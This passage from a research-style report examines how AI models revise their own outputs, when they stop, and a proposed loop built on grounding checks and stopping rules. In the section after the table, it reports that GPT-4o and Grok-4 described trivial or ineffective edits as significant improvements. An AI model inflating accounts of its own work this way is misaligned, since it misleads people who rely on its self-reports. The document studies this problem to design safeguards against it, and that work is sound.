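| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

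GPT-4o's changes made no measurable difference in any of the 20 comparisons, which spanned versions 1 to 96. Its instructions stayed at about 200 to 300 words, but about 30 per cent of the distinct words in each version were typically new. Between versions 49 and 50, it kept the same eight sections and replaced words such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded", then described the result as a significant improvement. GPT-4o was also the judge, so it may have missed small differences.

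The other models kept revising when they should have stopped, each in a different way. In one late round, Grok-4 added only "health literacy" to a list, but its output described this as a genuine step forward. Gemini 3 Pro kept replacing its whole persona, for example changing "Strategic Thought Partner" to "High-Fidelity Cognitive Co-Processor". GPT-5.1's instructions grew from roughly 800 to 2,400 words, and older versions of them did better in the comparisons, but the model did not detect the decline.

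A rule that ends revision when edits become small would have stopped Grok-4 early. It would probably never have stopped GPT-4o, whose consecutive versions shared only about half their vocabulary even though the answers stayed much the same.

The Claude models seem to have lost little by stopping early. Most of their successful changes came in the first version, which replaced a blank page. They made only six later changes in these runs, and comparisons of these changes split evenly between better, worse and no consistent choice.

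The task also affected whether runs stopped. Across six models, 15 of 18 runs stopped when the model had no assigned goal, compared with nine when it had to make itself happier and seven when it had to make itself better. An open-ended request to improve gives a model little reason to conclude it has finished.

A model's decision to stop is also weak evidence that the text is sound. In 631 notes explaining their tests and decisions, the models never considered that a difference between two answers might be due to chance. A model can also stop too early, as ChatGPT would have done when it found nothing wrong with nearly all of its mathematics solutions. Stroganov's results cover only how models judge improvement, so they don't show whether models recognise unsupported claims.

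### Stopping when no unsupported claims remain

The rule best suited to limiting fabrication is to stop revising when a grounding check finds no unsupported claims. This rule would still miss unsupported claims that the checker wrongly accepts. It would also miss facts lost during revision, so a second check should look for the facts that the text must contain.

The rule may also fail to stop the loop when it should. Suppose a checker has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each supported claim, independently of the others. A text whose 20 claims are all supported then has a 12 per cent chance (0.9^20) of passing, so the loop would usually send the editor back to change claims that were already supported. The loop therefore also needs a limit on the number of rounds, and the editor must be free to leave a flagged claim unchanged.

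The following loop combines anchoring, checking and several stopping rules.

1. Save the source and the first draft, which becomes the kept version. List the facts from the source that the text must contain.
2. Check every claim in the kept version against the source, recompute its numbers where the data are available, and look for each required fact. List the faults.
3. Stop if there are no faults, if two rounds in a row have produced no acceptable edit, or if three rounds have passed.
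4. If new evidence has overturned much of the text, write a new draft from the updated source and begin again.
5. Otherwise, give the model the source, the kept version and the list of faults. Ask for replacements that each quote one exact passage, and allow it to propose none.
6. Let a program make the replacements and leave the rest of the text untouched.
7. Compare each edited passage with the source and the previous version. Keep the edit only if it removes a fault and adds none, and otherwise restore the old passage.
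8. Return to step 2. When the loop stops, deliver the kept version with any remaining faults marked for a person to check.

This loop combines methods from different sources, and nobody has tested it as a whole. *Science or Slop?* tested a similar combination of edits to specific passages, review and rollback, but counted changes to numbers and citations rather than all unsupported claims. Shi and Li tested exact replacements on short answers. Nguyen and Bagci tested automatic recomputation in a single revision of each paper. The rule for accepting edits comes from mathematics, where a program can check proofs far more consistently than a model can judge prose.

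The limit of three rounds is a convention. The code experiments suggest that most gains come early, but no experiment shows that three rounds suit a long report better than two or five. There is also little evidence for showing the source in every round, although doing so adds little computation when the source is short. Researchers could find out which parts of the loop matter by removing one at a time and counting the unsupported and lost claims after every round.
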